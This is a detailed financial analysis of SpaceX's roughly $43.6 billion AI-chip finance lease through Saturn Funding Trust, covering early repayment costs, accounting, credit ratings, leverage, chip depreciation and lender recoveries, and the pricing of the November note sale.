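The interest rates suggest a much smaller amount of subordinated notes. The main piece yielded about 8.26%, and SpaceX's average rate is 8.28%. A large piece of costlier subordinated notes would have raised the average more. If the subordinated notes cost 8.75%, the highest rate mentioned in October press reports, and everything else cost 8.26%, they would make up about 4% of the debt, or less than $2 billion. This estimate is rough because it moves by about $0.9 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point in the average, and because the amount of subordinated notes could be larger if the bank loan or senior piece were cheaper.

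The division matters only to the investors and doesn't change what SpaceX pays, because its rent covers all the pieces at their average rate.

### Can SpaceX repay early?

Musk wrote in October that most of the debt was callable. SpaceX can indeed end a lease early, but Second Order by TKN reports that it must then pay the outstanding balance plus a "make-whole amount", which compensates lenders for the interest they lose when a borrower repays early. In the usual formula, the borrower pays the present value of all remaining payments, discounted at the Treasury yield plus a small margin.

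Two years into the $1 billion batch, SpaceX would have made eight of its 19 payments and would still owe $492 million, plus $61 million in interest over the remaining term. If Treasuries yielded 5% and the margin were half a point, the make-whole amount would be about $19 million. If SpaceX's credit had improved enough for it to borrow at 6.5%, replacing the lease would save about $13 million in interest, less than it would have to pay to end the lease early.

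On those assumptions, SpaceX would gain from refinancing only if it could borrow at under 5.5%, half a percentage point above the US government's rate. Its June bonds, sold when investors were much keener on AI debt, had spreads of at least 1.06 points. Musk was right that SpaceX can repay early, but his word "callable" suggests much more freedom than the lease gives, because the make-whole payment removes nearly all the benefit of refinancing at a lower rate. SpaceX might still repay early for other reasons, such as to sell the chips or to escape a restriction in the lease.

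Musk wrote about the debt almost four weeks before it priced. Some of the notes may be cheaper to repay early than others, but SpaceX would benefit only if it receives the saving under the lease.

### Where the debt appears in SpaceX's accounts

Companies have often used special purpose vehicles to keep borrowing "off balance sheet", meaning that their own accounts don't list the debt as a liability. The SpaceX deal resembles this because the notes are Saturn Funding Trust's debt. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease in the largest AI equipment financing* (2026) describes the deal as a finance lease "rather than a traditional equity or debt raise".

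A finance lease is a kind of debt in accounting terms. American rules require a company to treat a lease as a finance lease if it passes any one of five tests. One is whether the company is reasonably certain to use an option to buy the equipment, and a nominal price makes that very likely. Another is whether the payments are worth substantially all of the equipment's value, and SpaceX pays the full cost.

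SpaceX did not state in its December filing how it would record the lease, according to Second Order by TKN. It filed under an 8-K item that covers both direct financial obligations and off-balance-sheet arrangements, so the choice of item doesn't show which treatment it would use. Better clues are the lease's terms, SpaceX's use of the phrase "master finance lease" in October, and its treatment of an earlier chip lease with Valor. Pau and Weinberg found in SpaceX's confidential prospectus that it had recorded that lease as $4.5 billion of debt.

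When all the equipment has arrived, SpaceX should show about $51.3 billion of chips among its assets and, before repayments, about $43.6 billion of lease debt among its liabilities. The lease debt alone is about 1.7 times the size of the June bonds. Even if the auditors somehow classed the deal as an operating lease, SpaceX would still have to report a liability, because American rules now put almost all leases of more than a year on the balance sheet. If they decided that SpaceX controlled the vehicle, the notes themselves would appear in its accounts.

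A company records a lease on its balance sheet when it gets the use of the equipment, and SpaceX will not get the first chips until 2027. Its balance sheet for the end of 2026 should therefore show almost none of the $43.6 billion commitment, although SpaceX will have to describe it in the notes to its accounts.

After that, SpaceX's spending will still look smaller in its profit figures than it is, because the company will spread the cost of the chips over the years it expects to use them, not over the lease. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, assumes six years for its equipment, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If SpaceX does the same, the $1 billion batch will reduce its profit by about $232 million in the first year, with $167 million in depreciation and $65 million in interest. By then, it will have paid $394 million in cash for the batch, including the upfront $150 million.

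The effect on free cash flow is larger. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on equipment and buildings. If SpaceX borrowed $43.6 billion and bought the chips itself, its free cash flow would fall by the full amount. Under the lease, the vehicle pays the suppliers, and SpaceX records its principal repayments alongside bond repayments, outside free cash flow. Of the $52.6 billion SpaceX would pay in quarterly rent, only the roughly $9 billion of interest reduces free cash flow. Investors in June charged SpaceX extra because of its negative cash flow, which could improve in 2027 simply because SpaceX is leasing the chips rather than buying them.

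## Why the notes were rated above SpaceX itself

Moody's rated the main tranche of the lease notes A3, and KBRA, a smaller American agency, rated it A-, according to press reports of the November sale. Both grades are the lowest in the single-A tier. All three large agencies rate SpaceX, whose rent repays the notes, in the BBB tier.

| Agency | SpaceX | Main tranche of the lease notes |
|---|---|---|
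| Moody's | Baa1 | A3 |
| Fitch | BBB+ | none reported |
| S&P | BBB | none reported |
| KBRA | none reported | A- |

Only Moody's is reported to have rated both the notes and SpaceX, and it rated the notes one notch, or step, higher. S&P gives SpaceX the lowest rating of the agencies. If S&P had rated the notes and also added one notch, they would have been rated BBB+, below the single-A tier. The party raising the money chooses which agencies to hire, and that choice may partly explain the single-A rating.

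S&P and Fitch base a company's rating on the chance of default alone, while Moody's also counts how much lenders would lose. Two debts that depend on the same company can therefore have different ratings if holders of one would recover more of their money. A rating does not cover the price a holder could get by selling next month, so the June bonds could fall, as they did, without any reported change in SpaceX's ratings.

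### SpaceX's own ratings

All three large agencies published their ratings of SpaceX on 18 June, each with a stable outlook, Reuters reported. A stable outlook means the agency does not expect to change the rating soon.

The case for investment grade began with SpaceX's launch and satellite businesses. Fitch cited the company's lead in commercial launch, a market that is hard to enter, and its fast-growing revenue from Starlink and from renting out computing power (*SpaceX receives an investment-grade rating of BBB+ from Fitch Ratings*, 2026). Fitch also counted more than $90 billion of liquidity, or cash and other money the company can reach quickly (*SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*). Moody's expected revenue and earnings to grow strongly through 2028, mostly because of Starlink, which had 12 million subscribers in early June (Euronews, 2026).

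Cape Fear Advisors noted that Moody's used its method for telecoms companies. That method suited SpaceX better in June than in November, because by the third quarter more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from AI, where it depends on a few very large customers. One customer supplied 35% of all revenue that quarter, or about $5.1 billion, according to *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease* (Moadel, 2026). That customer was probably Anthropic, since Google's payments had not yet begun. If so, Anthropic was buying more than its $1.25 billion a month and supplied about two thirds of AI revenue.

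Moody's treated the Anthropic and Google contracts, together worth about $75 billion, as evidence of the AI division's potential, but most of that money is not guaranteed. Google is due to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, but its contract allows termination on 90 days' notice after 2026, and Anthropic's contract already allows this, according to Cape Fear Advisors. From January 2027, SpaceX can therefore count on only about three months of payments from the two companies, or $6.5 billion.

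The agencies' main worry was cash. According to an earlier Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026), S&P expects SpaceX's annual cash shortfall to grow sharply in 2027 and again in 2028. S&P also expects borrowings to rise from close to zero in June 2026, after adjusting for cash and leases, to $132 billion in 2028. Naveen Sarma, S&P's main analyst for SpaceX, said that weighing these risks against the company's market position had made the debate unusually complicated. Moody's and Fitch also marked SpaceX down for Musk's control, which limits how far an independent board can check him.

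All three agencies nevertheless described the shortfall as a choice, reasoning that SpaceX is losing cash because it is building so fast and that it could build more slowly. S&P does not regard such shortfalls as unusual. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for all six hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) that the agency covers.

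Under this reasoning, the BBB ratings depend on SpaceX's willingness to cut spending. Fitch said it expected the company to put off discretionary spending if money became hard to raise. S&P expected $495 billion of capital spending from 2026 to 2028 and regarded about half as discretionary. The lease commits SpaceX to as much as $51.3 billion of equipment. If all of that came out of the discretionary half, SpaceX could no longer cut about a fifth of the spending that S&P considered discretionary.

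### Debt against earnings

Rating agencies judge how much debt a company can bear mainly by its leverage, which is its debt divided by its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). A company with $30 billion of debt and $10 billion of EBITDA has leverage of 3.0.

S&P's rating assumes that SpaceX's leverage will stay below 2.0, and SpaceX has told S&P that it will issue shares if leverage approaches 3. Fitch may downgrade the company if leverage stays above 2.5. In June, Fitch forecast leverage of 1.7 for 2026 and 1.9 for 2027.

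Fitch calculated that SpaceX had $38 billion of debt at the end of September. Nearly all of it was the $25 billion of June bonds and the earlier chip financing from Valor, which had grown to $13.3 billion by the end of June. The new lease will add as much as $43.6 billion, bringing the total to as much as $81.6 billion. The ratio of debt to EBITDA depends heavily on which EBITDA figure is used.

| EBITDA used | EBITDA | Leverage without the lease | Leverage with the lease |
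|---|---|---|---|
| S&P's base in Cape Fear Advisors' calculation | $9.8 billion | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $14.0 billion | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| William Blair's forecast for 2026 | $19.5 billion | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| William Blair's forecast for 2027 | $47.3 billion | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The first two EBITDA figures are derived from ratios that Cape Fear Advisors published in October. The forecasts come from *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation* by Louie DiPalma, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair. The last row is the fairest match for the lease, because SpaceX will not owe the $43.6 billion until the chips arrive in 2027, when they should be generating some revenue. It is also the most speculative, because it assumes that EBITDA will more than double in a year.

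With $81.6 billion of debt, SpaceX needs annual EBITDA of about $33 billion to stay within Fitch's limit of 2.5 times EBITDA, which is 2.3 times its annualized second-quarter figure. Third-quarter earnings were probably higher because AI revenue had jumped, but they would still need to grow substantially to reach that level.

The table shows gross leverage, which ignores cash. Net leverage subtracts cash from debt, and on that measure SpaceX has no net debt. By Fitch's count, it had $89.9 billion of cash and short-term securities at the end of September, $51.9 billion more than its debt. If the whole lease is added to debt and the $7.7 billion that SpaceX must pay upfront is deducted from cash, cash of $82.2 billion still slightly exceeds debt of $81.6 billion. S&P uses a net measure and put SpaceX's adjusted debt at zero at the end of June, while Fitch's limit applies to gross leverage.

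Net debt is the wrong measure for SpaceX because the company intends to spend its cash. S&P's forecast of $132 billion in borrowings for 2028 assumes the cash will be spent. With that much debt, SpaceX would need EBITDA of $66 billion for leverage of 2.0. If EBITDA stayed at William Blair's 2027 figure, leverage would be 2.8, close to the point at which SpaceX has said it would sell shares.

EBITDA also makes a business that rents out chips look stronger than it is. Under a finance lease, the cost of the chips is recorded as depreciation and interest, both of which EBITDA leaves out. Once the chips are running, the income from them raises EBITDA, but the rent of up to $12.8 billion a year does not reduce it. This distortion matters less for a telecoms company, whose cables last for decades, than for SpaceX, which will have to replace its chips much sooner, probably with more borrowed money.

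### The argument for a higher rating on the notes

Judging by the signed lease, the notes' rating probably depends on SpaceX's credit and the chips themselves. SpaceX owes the rent even if Anthropic and Google leave, so their contracts matter only because they help SpaceX pay it. The December filing does not name the chip maker, so it does not show whether Nvidia has promised to support the chips' value.

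From those two, the argument for rating the notes above the company runs as follows:

- SpaceX must pay the full rent whatever happens to the chips.
- The rent pays down the debt steadily, so lenders have less at risk as the chips age.
- If SpaceX stops paying, lenders can recover money from the chips as well as from SpaceX.
- Lenders should therefore lose less, on average, than holders of SpaceX's ordinary bonds.

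The first premise rests on the hell-or-high-water clause. Under many ordinary contracts, a customer can withhold payment if the equipment breaks or the supplier fails to do its part, but this clause removes that right. If a batch of chips proves faulty or a better chip makes it obsolete, SpaceX has to keep paying and pursue any claim against the supplier separately. SpaceX also signed the lease itself. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, calls a guarantee from the tenant's parent company "the foundation of an IG-rated structure rather than a refinement", and SpaceX's signature serves the same purpose because SpaceX is the parent.

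But the clause cannot raise the notes' rating above SpaceX's, because it doesn't help if SpaceX has no money. It makes the notes about as safe as SpaceX's bonds by removing SpaceX's excuses for not paying. Without it, the notes would be riskier, because their holders would also be exposed to broken or late chips. The protection is weaker before delivery, since the rent on a batch starts only when its lease does.

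The second premise, that the debt is repaid quickly, also explains less of the higher rating than it seems to. Lenders prefer to be repaid over five years rather than all at once at the end, but agencies do not usually rate a company's shorter debts above its longer ones. Quick repayment helps because chips lose value quickly. After two years, SpaceX would owe about 49% of a batch's original price, so lenders would be fully covered if the chips could still be sold for that much.

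So the extra notch must come mainly from the third premise. If, as before, the chance of default is 1% a year and unsecured lenders recover 40% of their money, a lender with no claim on the chips would expect to lose 1.5% of its money over the two and a half years that the average dollar in the lease is on loan.

Now suppose the chips would fetch a third of what SpaceX still owed. The vehicle would collect that third and claim the other two thirds from SpaceX alongside the unsecured lenders, recovering 40% of that claim. Its total recovery would be 60%, and the expected loss would fall to 1.0%. SpaceX is just as likely to default, but lenders expect to lose a third less. Under a method that counts losses, such as Moody's, that could plausibly justify one notch, and the chips wouldn't need to sell for close to their original price.

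SpaceX's 15% upfront payment and the subordinated notes give holders of the senior notes a little more protection than this.

However, the lenders' hold on the chips has a legal weakness. The law would probably treat the lease as a sale on credit, so the vehicle would have to wait for a bankruptcy court's permission before repossessing the chips. By contrast, American bankruptcy law lets airlines' lenders repossess an aircraft after 60 days unless the airline keeps up its payments, which is one reason agencies have often rated aircraft debt well above the airline. No such rule covers AI chips, which would also lose value much faster than aircraft during a court delay.

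### One company behind nearly all the cash

One objection to the higher rating is that the noteholders still depend on SpaceX. If all goes well, every dollar they receive will come from a company that no large agency rates above the BBB tier. Clifford Chance similarly says that good lease terms can improve the rating of bonds repaid from leases, but only up to a ceiling.

The notes and the June bonds depend equally on SpaceX, so that dependence alone doesn't make the notes worse, but it does weaken the case for rating them a notch higher. SpaceX would be most likely to stop paying after a collapse in demand for AI computing, which would also make used chips hard to sell. If the chips then fetched nothing, the vehicle would recover the same 40% as other creditors, and the third premise would fail. An agency that values the chips at normal market prices will overstate the protection, because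 lenders will need to sell them when demand is weak.

KBRA's *AI Credit* offers a general answer to this objection. It sorts chip-backed debts by their source of repayment and argues that their quality depends more on how durable the cash flow is than on the hardware alone. KBRA (2026) lists dependence on a single customer among the risks, along with the chips' resale value and the difficulty of replacing the company that runs them. By these standards, one financially strong company that cannot cancel may be a better source of repayment than several customers who can. SpaceX might also have good reason to keep paying for the chips even in bankruptcy, as long as the chips earned more than they cost to rent.

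This answer is reasonable, but it makes the rating depend more on SpaceX than on the chips. If the cash flow matters more than the hardware, and the cash flow depends on SpaceX's promise, then the A- suggests that KBRA thinks better of SpaceX than S&P does.

KBRA rated $14 billion of notes for a data centre in Michigan BBB, two notches below the SpaceX notes. The Michigan notes are also repaid from leases guaranteed by a single company rated in the BBB range, in this case Oracle. KBRA expected the income from those leases to exceed the debt payments by about 14% on average, while SpaceX's rent covers principal and interest with essentially nothing to spare. However, the Michigan notes carry construction risk, which KBRA considered well controlled, and the SpaceX notes do not. The SpaceX lease also runs for only about five years. These last two differences may explain part of the rating gap,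 but KBRA probably also considers SpaceX the stronger payer.

Apollo's own lending suggests that it, too, relies mainly on SpaceX for repayment. In February 2026 it lent $3.5 billion towards a $5.4 billion purchase of chips that a Valor fund leased to SpaceX for five years, according to State Street Global Advisors' *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. Those chips could have lost 35% of their value before they were worth less than Apollo's loan, while investors in the later lease notes accepted a cushion of 15%. Between the two deals, SpaceX went public and obtained three investment-grade ratings, but chips did not become a safer asset.

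A one-notch gap between the notes and SpaceX therefore seems defensible. A larger gap would be hard to justify without much more confidence in the chips. If S&P is right to rate SpaceX BBB, then A- is one notch too high for the notes.

### How the agencies treated SpaceX after October

Fitch commented on 28 October, two days after SpaceX disclosed the commitment letter. It left SpaceX's rating at BBB+ because the lease would pay for computing capacity that Fitch's forecast already included, Moadel reported.

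The comment also changes how to read a warning that Cape Fear Advisors had published three weeks earlier. Cape Fear calculated that, under Fitch's forecast, SpaceX could borrow only about $12.1 billion more before its leverage passed 2.5, less than a third of the $40 billion it wanted. Cape Fear assumed that Fitch expected no new debt, in which case Fitch's 2027 leverage forecast of 1.9 implies EBITDA of $20.2 billion. If the forecast included debt on the scale of the lease, the same 1.9 implies EBITDA of about $43 billion, not far from William Blair's $47.3 billion. Fitch may have expected that kind of growth all along. Or it may have expected SpaceX to buy the chips with cash. In that case, the lease will leave SpaceX with both more debt and more cash than Fitch forecast, and gross leverage could still pass the limit.

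Fitch's explanation also leaves out a drawback of the lease. SpaceX could have cancelled or delayed a plan to buy chips with its own cash, but once it accepts chips under the lease, it has to pay for them. The clause that makes the notes safer therefore takes away some of SpaceX's freedom to cut spending, and its own rating depends on that freedom. Fitch might reply that SpaceX still has plenty of other spending it could cut, which is true for now.

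There is no public sign that Moody's or S&P changed SpaceX's rating after the October commitment. Moody's must have considered SpaceX's credit again when it rated the notes in November, and it would probably not have assigned an A3 if it was about to downgrade SpaceX, which pays the rent. S&P already expected heavy borrowing. It puts SpaceX's debt capacity at $78.5 billion, and the lease would use about 56% of that.

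Holders of the June bonds have more reason for concern than the unchanged ratings suggest. Once all the chips have arrived, chip financing from Apollo's vehicle and Valor will make up about 70% of SpaceX's debt. Those lenders can recover their money from the chips first, and if that isn't enough, they can claim the rest from SpaceX on the same footing as the bondholders. Agencies sometimes rate a company's unsecured bonds below the company itself when too much other debt has a better claim on its assets. SpaceX is probably not close to that point, because Starlink and its rockets are still outside these deals, but each further chip lease would bring it closer.

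## What lenders could recover from the chips

If SpaceX stopped paying, Saturn Funding Trust's two valuable assets would be the chips and its claim on SpaceX for the unpaid rent. The noteholders own neither directly, so they would depend on the trust, or whoever took control of it on their behalf, to turn both into cash.

### Collecting the rent and taking the chips

After a default, a lessor can usually demand all the remaining rent at once and sue for it. The hell-or-high-water clause leaves SpaceX few defences, so if SpaceX had the money but refused to pay, the vehicle could expect to win without repossessing the chips. If SpaceX were bankrupt, the court would freeze the lawsuit, and the vehicle would wait with the June bondholders for a share of whatever was left.

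The chips are collateral, property that a lender can take if the borrower fails to pay. Outside bankruptcy, American law lets a lender repossess equipment peacefully and sell it on commercially reasonable terms. If the law treats the SpaceX lease as a sale on credit, the vehicle would keep the proceeds up to the amount owed, return any surplus to SpaceX and claim any shortfall as ordinary debt.

That treatment matters even more in bankruptcy. SpaceX would have to keep paying the full rent or return the chips under a true lease, but under a sale on credit it could ask the court to let it keep the chips and repay only what they were then worth, with interest. A low resale value can therefore hurt lenders even if no chips are sold. For example, if SpaceX owed $492 million on a batch worth $300 million, the vehicle would have a secured claim for $300 million and an unsecured claim for the other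 $192 million.

Moody's expects the chips to run in US data centres, most of which SpaceX owns, operates and controls, according to InternetUA's *Чи полетять чипи Nvidia в космос* (2026). Because the chips would be in the US, lenders could enforce their claim in American courts, but SpaceX's control of the buildings would make the chips harder to seize. A lender would have to get into the buildings, disconnect the racks and find another site with enough power. The chips would usually be worth more left running where they are, but that requires SpaceX's electricity and staff. The right to take the chips may therefore be most useful as a threat in negotiations.

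### The orbit clause

Musk wants to put AI data centres in orbit, where lenders could not repossess anything. The Financial Times reported in November that lenders had tried to prevent SpaceX from launching the chips that back this debt. An earlier proposal for the deal would have let lenders challenge a launch in court, according to Wilkins (2026), in *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon’s Genius Idea to Blast Billions of Dollars*.

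SpaceX said it would use these chips on Earth, InternetUA reported. But that statement is weaker than a clause in the lease, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the lease kept the Earth-only clause. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) says the lease may lack a written Earth-only guarantee. The December filing doesn't settle this either because, according to Second Order by TKN, it doesn't name the data centres.

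Lenders had some reason to ask whether SpaceX would launch the chips into space. Musk believes that space could offer the cheapest computing in as little as three years, according to State Street Global Advisors, and the leases will run until about 2032. But SpaceX seems unlikely to launch many of these chips, because they would be several years old by the time it could launch them in quantity. Launching an old chip costs as much as launching a new one of the same weight, so SpaceX would have good reason to send new ones.

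SpaceX would still owe the rent after a launch. But lenders would lose the extra protection that the chips provide, which is the main reason for rating the notes higher than SpaceX itself.

### How fast AI chips lose value

Companies that own AI chips spread the cost over the chips' estimated useful life, which they disclose in their accounts. CoreWeave uses six years. In early 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that such long estimates inflate profits, because Nvidia releases new products every two or three years.

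These figures are managers' forecasts of how long equipment will stay useful, and forecasting a longer life raises reported profit. They do not measure resale value, since a six-year-old chip may still do useful work but sell for very little.

Rental prices are closer to market evidence. Amazon's cloud division introduced a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips in July 2023 at about $98 an hour and cut the price by 44% in June 2025, equivalent to a fall of roughly a quarter a year. But in January 2026 it raised the price of reserved time on servers with the similar H200 chip by about 15%. Smaller companies often charge much less than Amazon.

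A chip's resale value can fall faster than its rent. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, its owner makes $2 an hour. If the rent drops by a third, to $2, the owner's profit halves. The chip also loses value as it ages, even if rents stay the same, because it has fewer working years left.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once the company's Blackwell chips shipped in volume, nobody would take the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, even as a gift. In August 2026, when Nvidia wanted investors to lend against its chips, he said that software updates were extending their useful life, according to a press release (NVIDIA, 2026). The January price rise suggests that the joke was too pessimistic, but Huang's later claim served Nvidia's strong interest in easy credit for its customers.

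Banks and investors put a lower value on the chips and the infrastructure around them than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Apollo's February loan is consistent with this, since it covered only 65% of the price of the chips that Valor leased to SpaceX. Moody's and KBRA must have formed some view of the chips' value, but press accounts of their November ratings mention the lease terms without giving a resale value.

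None of this evidence comes from Vera Rubin systems, which have no resale history. There are reasons to expect them to lose value faster than the H100 did. Many data centres could house an H100 server with ordinary air cooling, but Nvidia sells Vera Rubin mainly as whole liquid-cooled racks that draw far more power, so fewer buyers could install a second-hand one. Nvidia also now plans a new generation about every year. But if computing stays as scarce as it was in 2026, buyers may still want two-year-old racks. The best anyone can do is test the debt against a range of declines in resale value.

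### Is the debt covered?

This example again uses the $1 billion batch, on which SpaceX pays $150 million upfront and repays the rest in 19 equal instalments. In the slow case, the chips lose 20% of their remaining value each year, which is close to spreading their cost evenly over six years. In the fast case, they lose 40% each year. The percentages below are the share of the debt that selling the chips would cover.

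| Years since the lease began | Owed ($ million) | Chips' value, slow decline | Chips' value, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 671 | 800 (119%) | 600 (89%) |
| 2 | 492 | 640 (130%) | 360 (73%) |
| 3 | 313 | 512 (163%) | 216 (69%) |

In the slow case, the chips are worth more than the debt at every date, by a growing margin, while in the fast case they are worth less than the debt after the first year. The chips cover the debt throughout if their value falls by less than about 30% a year. Lenders are most exposed around the end of the second year, when the chips have lost much of their value and SpaceX still owes nearly half of the chips' original price.

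The upfront payment means the chips can lose value faster before the debt exceeds what they are worth. Under the October terms, which required no upfront payment, they could have lost only about 25% a year before that happened. The signed lease gives lenders noticeably more protection, but not enough if the chips lose value as quickly as in the fast case.

A steady decline in rents would be enough to reach the dividing line. If rents fell by 15% a year, the batch would be worth about $717 million after one year, $491 million after two and $313 million after three, almost exactly what SpaceX would owe at the later two dates. This assumes that running costs start at a quarter of rental income and stay fixed in dollars, that the chips are worthless after six years, and that a buyer pays in proportion to the remaining profit. If rents fell by 25% a year, roughly the pace of Amazon's cut, the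 batch would be worth only about $306 million after two years, less than in the fast case. This crude model suggests that the chips would fully cover the debt only if rents stayed fairly stable.

Actual recoveries would also be lower than the table implies, for two reasons. First, the $1 billion includes "related equipment", some of which may be hard to sell separately. If a tenth of the price went on equipment with no resale value, two thirds of the 15% cushion would disappear on the first day.

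Second, a sale takes time. If SpaceX stopped paying just after its instalment at the end of year two, and the vehicle took a year to sell the chips, interest at the lease rate would raise the debt from $492 million to $533 million. The chips would fetch $512 million in the slow case, just short of the debt, and $216 million in the fast case, or 41% of it. A bankruptcy court can order payments to compensate a lender for the chips' loss of value during the delay, but a company that has run out of cash may struggle to make them.

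In the fast case, the shortfall across the whole lease after two years would be about $6.8 billion before any delay. The vehicle could claim that sum from SpaceX, and subordinated noteholders would bear the first losses on any amount it failed to collect.

### Chip prices in a default

Assuming that chip prices decline steadily probably overstates what lenders would recover, because the slump in AI demand most likely to make SpaceX default would also push down the price of used chips. Other owners would be selling too. If Musk is right that most neoclouds will fail or merge, many of their chips could reach the market at about the same time. The vehicle would then have to compete with those companies to sell equipment that originally cost up to $51.3 billion.

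If a slump halved the chips' value at the moment of default, they would cover 60% of the debt after one year, 65% after two and 82% after three in the slow case. In the fast case they would cover 45%, 37% and 34%. If the vehicle then recovered 40% of the remainder from SpaceX, lenders in the fast case would get back about 62% of their money in a default after two years, compared with 40% for the June bondholders.

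The chips are a poor guarantee of full repayment but a useful addition to SpaceX's promise to repay. For the debt to be rated one notch above SpaceX itself, the chips had to fetch only about a third of the amount owed. They would just manage that even if their value declined quickly and prices also halved. They would fall short if there were also a long court delay. A year's wait after the second anniversary would reduce the coverage to about 20% of the debt.

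SpaceX could also get into trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a long grounding of its rockets or a dispute over control of the company. Other firms might still want the chips in that case, and lenders could recover much of their money. But SpaceX now depends so heavily on AI that investors should give more weight to the case where its trouble comes from AI and fewer firms want the chips.

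### Nvidia's possible support

Nvidia could reduce this risk by promising to cover part of the loss if the chips sold for too little. Its wider financing programme reportedly includes such residual-value support of up to 25%, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

It is unclear whether the SpaceX deal belongs to the programme Nvidia announced in August, under which it would work with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, with the computing equipment as collateral (Gillespie, 2026). Four of the six, Apollo, Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and KKR, also arranged or helped fund the SpaceX deal. But at the time of the announcement, the six had signed only memorandums of understanding and had yet to sign final agreements. The press release mentions no guarantee of the chips' value and describes the firms as underwriting the investments independently.

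Nothing public shows that Nvidia supports the value of SpaceX's chips. In October, Cape Fear Advisors sensibly suggested checking whether the deal's documents would name Nvidia as a party. The December filing does not name it. The agencies' reported reasons for their ratings concern the lease. Nvidia is rated Aa1 and AA, much higher than SpaceX, so the sellers would have had every reason to advertise its backing. Nvidia probably provides no such backing, although a private side agreement remains possible.

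Nvidia gave this kind of support elsewhere in August, when it signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will use. The guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). If Nvidia had guaranteed SpaceX's rent, investors could have relied on Nvidia's credit instead of SpaceX's. A guarantee of the chips' value would protect them less, since it would help only if SpaceX defaulted and the chips then sold badly.

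A minimum price promised by Nvidia would still be worth a good deal in a slump. If the minimum were 25% of the original cost, lenders could count on $250 million from the $1 billion batch. In the fast case with halved prices, that would raise coverage from 37% to 51% after two years and from 34% to 80% after three. It would add nothing after one year, because the chips would still fetch $300 million. For the whole lease, the promise could cost Nvidia up to $12.8 billion, and Nvidia would probably have to pay when its own sales were falling.

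## The November sale: price, orders and buyers

The lease notes yielded more than SpaceX's unsecured bonds, even though buyers of the notes can look to the chips as well as to SpaceX for repayment. The main piece of the notes priced on 19 November to yield 8.259%, while SpaceX's 2031 bond yielded about 7.2%.

### What each piece paid

The vehicle sold its $32 billion of bonds in three parts, and 财联社 gives terms for two of them. The largest, of $25.2 billion, reportedly paid 3.45 percentage points more than Treasuries. Another, of $4.37 billion and due in 2031, yielded 7.666%, or 2.90 points more than Treasuries. Subtracting each spread from its yield gives a Treasury yield of about 4.8% in both cases, so the figures are consistent.

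The third part must come to about $2.4 billion, or $2.5 billion if EconoTimes's figure of $32.1 billion for the whole bond sale is right. The price of that part is not public. The terms of the $11.6 billion that investors provided outside the bond sale are not public either, but SpaceX's average rate gives a fair idea of what the $11.6 billion cost.

SpaceX pays a fixed average of about 8.28% on $43.6 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, or $3.61 billion a year before repaying any principal. The two pieces with known prices account for $2.42 billion of that, so the other $14 billion must cost about $1.19 billion a year, or 8.5%. If the third part of the bond sale yielded between 7.67% and 8.26%, the debt outside the sale cost 8.6% to 8.7%.

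| Piece | Amount | Yield | Spread over Treasuries (points) | Yield above SpaceX's 2031 bond (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main notes | $25.2 billion | 8.259% | 3.45 | 1.06 |
| Notes due 2031 | $4.37 billion | 7.666% | 2.90 | 0.47 |
| Third part of the bond sale | about $2.4 billion | not public | – | – |
| Debt outside the bond sale | about $11.6 billion | 8.6% to 8.7% (estimate) | – | 1.4 to 1.5 |

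The subordinated notes probably total $7 billion to $10 billion, much more than the $2 billion or less that a single senior rate of 8.26% would imply. The cheaper 2031 notes lower the average rate, so there must be more of the expensive subordinated debt to offset them. The estimate would be too high if SpaceX's lease rate includes fees on top of what investors earn.

The two known pieces come from the same issuer and depend on the same tenant, yet the main one yields 0.59 percentage points more. Maturity explains little of the gap, because the sellers priced both against nearly the same Treasury yield. Size alone can't explain it either, because nobody would have accepted 7.67% on the smaller piece if an otherwise similar one offered 8.26%. The smaller piece must be safer or have better terms.

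财联社 calls the main notes "A3" and the smaller ones "A2". These may be Moody's ratings, since Moody's rated the main notes A3, in which case the smaller notes are one notch safer. Or they may be class names, which issuers often number this way, and the third part would then presumably be A1. Even if they are ratings, one notch is a weak explanation for a half-point difference. In June the average BB bond paid only two thirds of a point more than the average BBB bond, despite a three-notch gap. Buyers of the smaller notes probably also get paid sooner or have better protection against early repayment.

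### How the price moved from October

On 7 October, the day after the Financial Times reported SpaceX's request, the spread on its 2056 bond widened by 0.09 percentage points to 2.36, according to 张 in *SpaceX债券遭抛售、CDS飙至新高，400亿借贷计划引发市场担忧*, on Wallstreetcn. The spread had been 1.75 points at issue in June, so only about a seventh of the widening since then came after the news. The annual price of five-year insurance against a SpaceX default rose to a record 1.94% of the insured amount, from about 1.10% when trading began in June.

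The first prices for the new debt came two weeks later, on 22 October, when DiMauro and Hoffman reported about 8.3% for the lowest-rated portion and about 7.75% for a safer piece backed by some of SpaceX's chips. The next day, Bloomberg reported that volatile credit markets were raising the cost, according to EconoTimes' *Credit Costs Complicate SpaceX’s Proposed $40 Billion Nvidia Chip Plan* (2026). Hoffman reported that by 26 October the most expensive slice was to cost as much as 8.75%.

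The lowest-rated portion at 8.3% doesn't correspond to November's main notes at 8.26%, although the rates are close. The main notes have a single-A rating and rank above the subordinated notes, so they can't be the lowest-rated portion of the final deal. The similarity between these rates, and between the 7.75% on the safer piece and the 7.67% on the 2031 notes, therefore doesn't show that the price hardly moved in four weeks.

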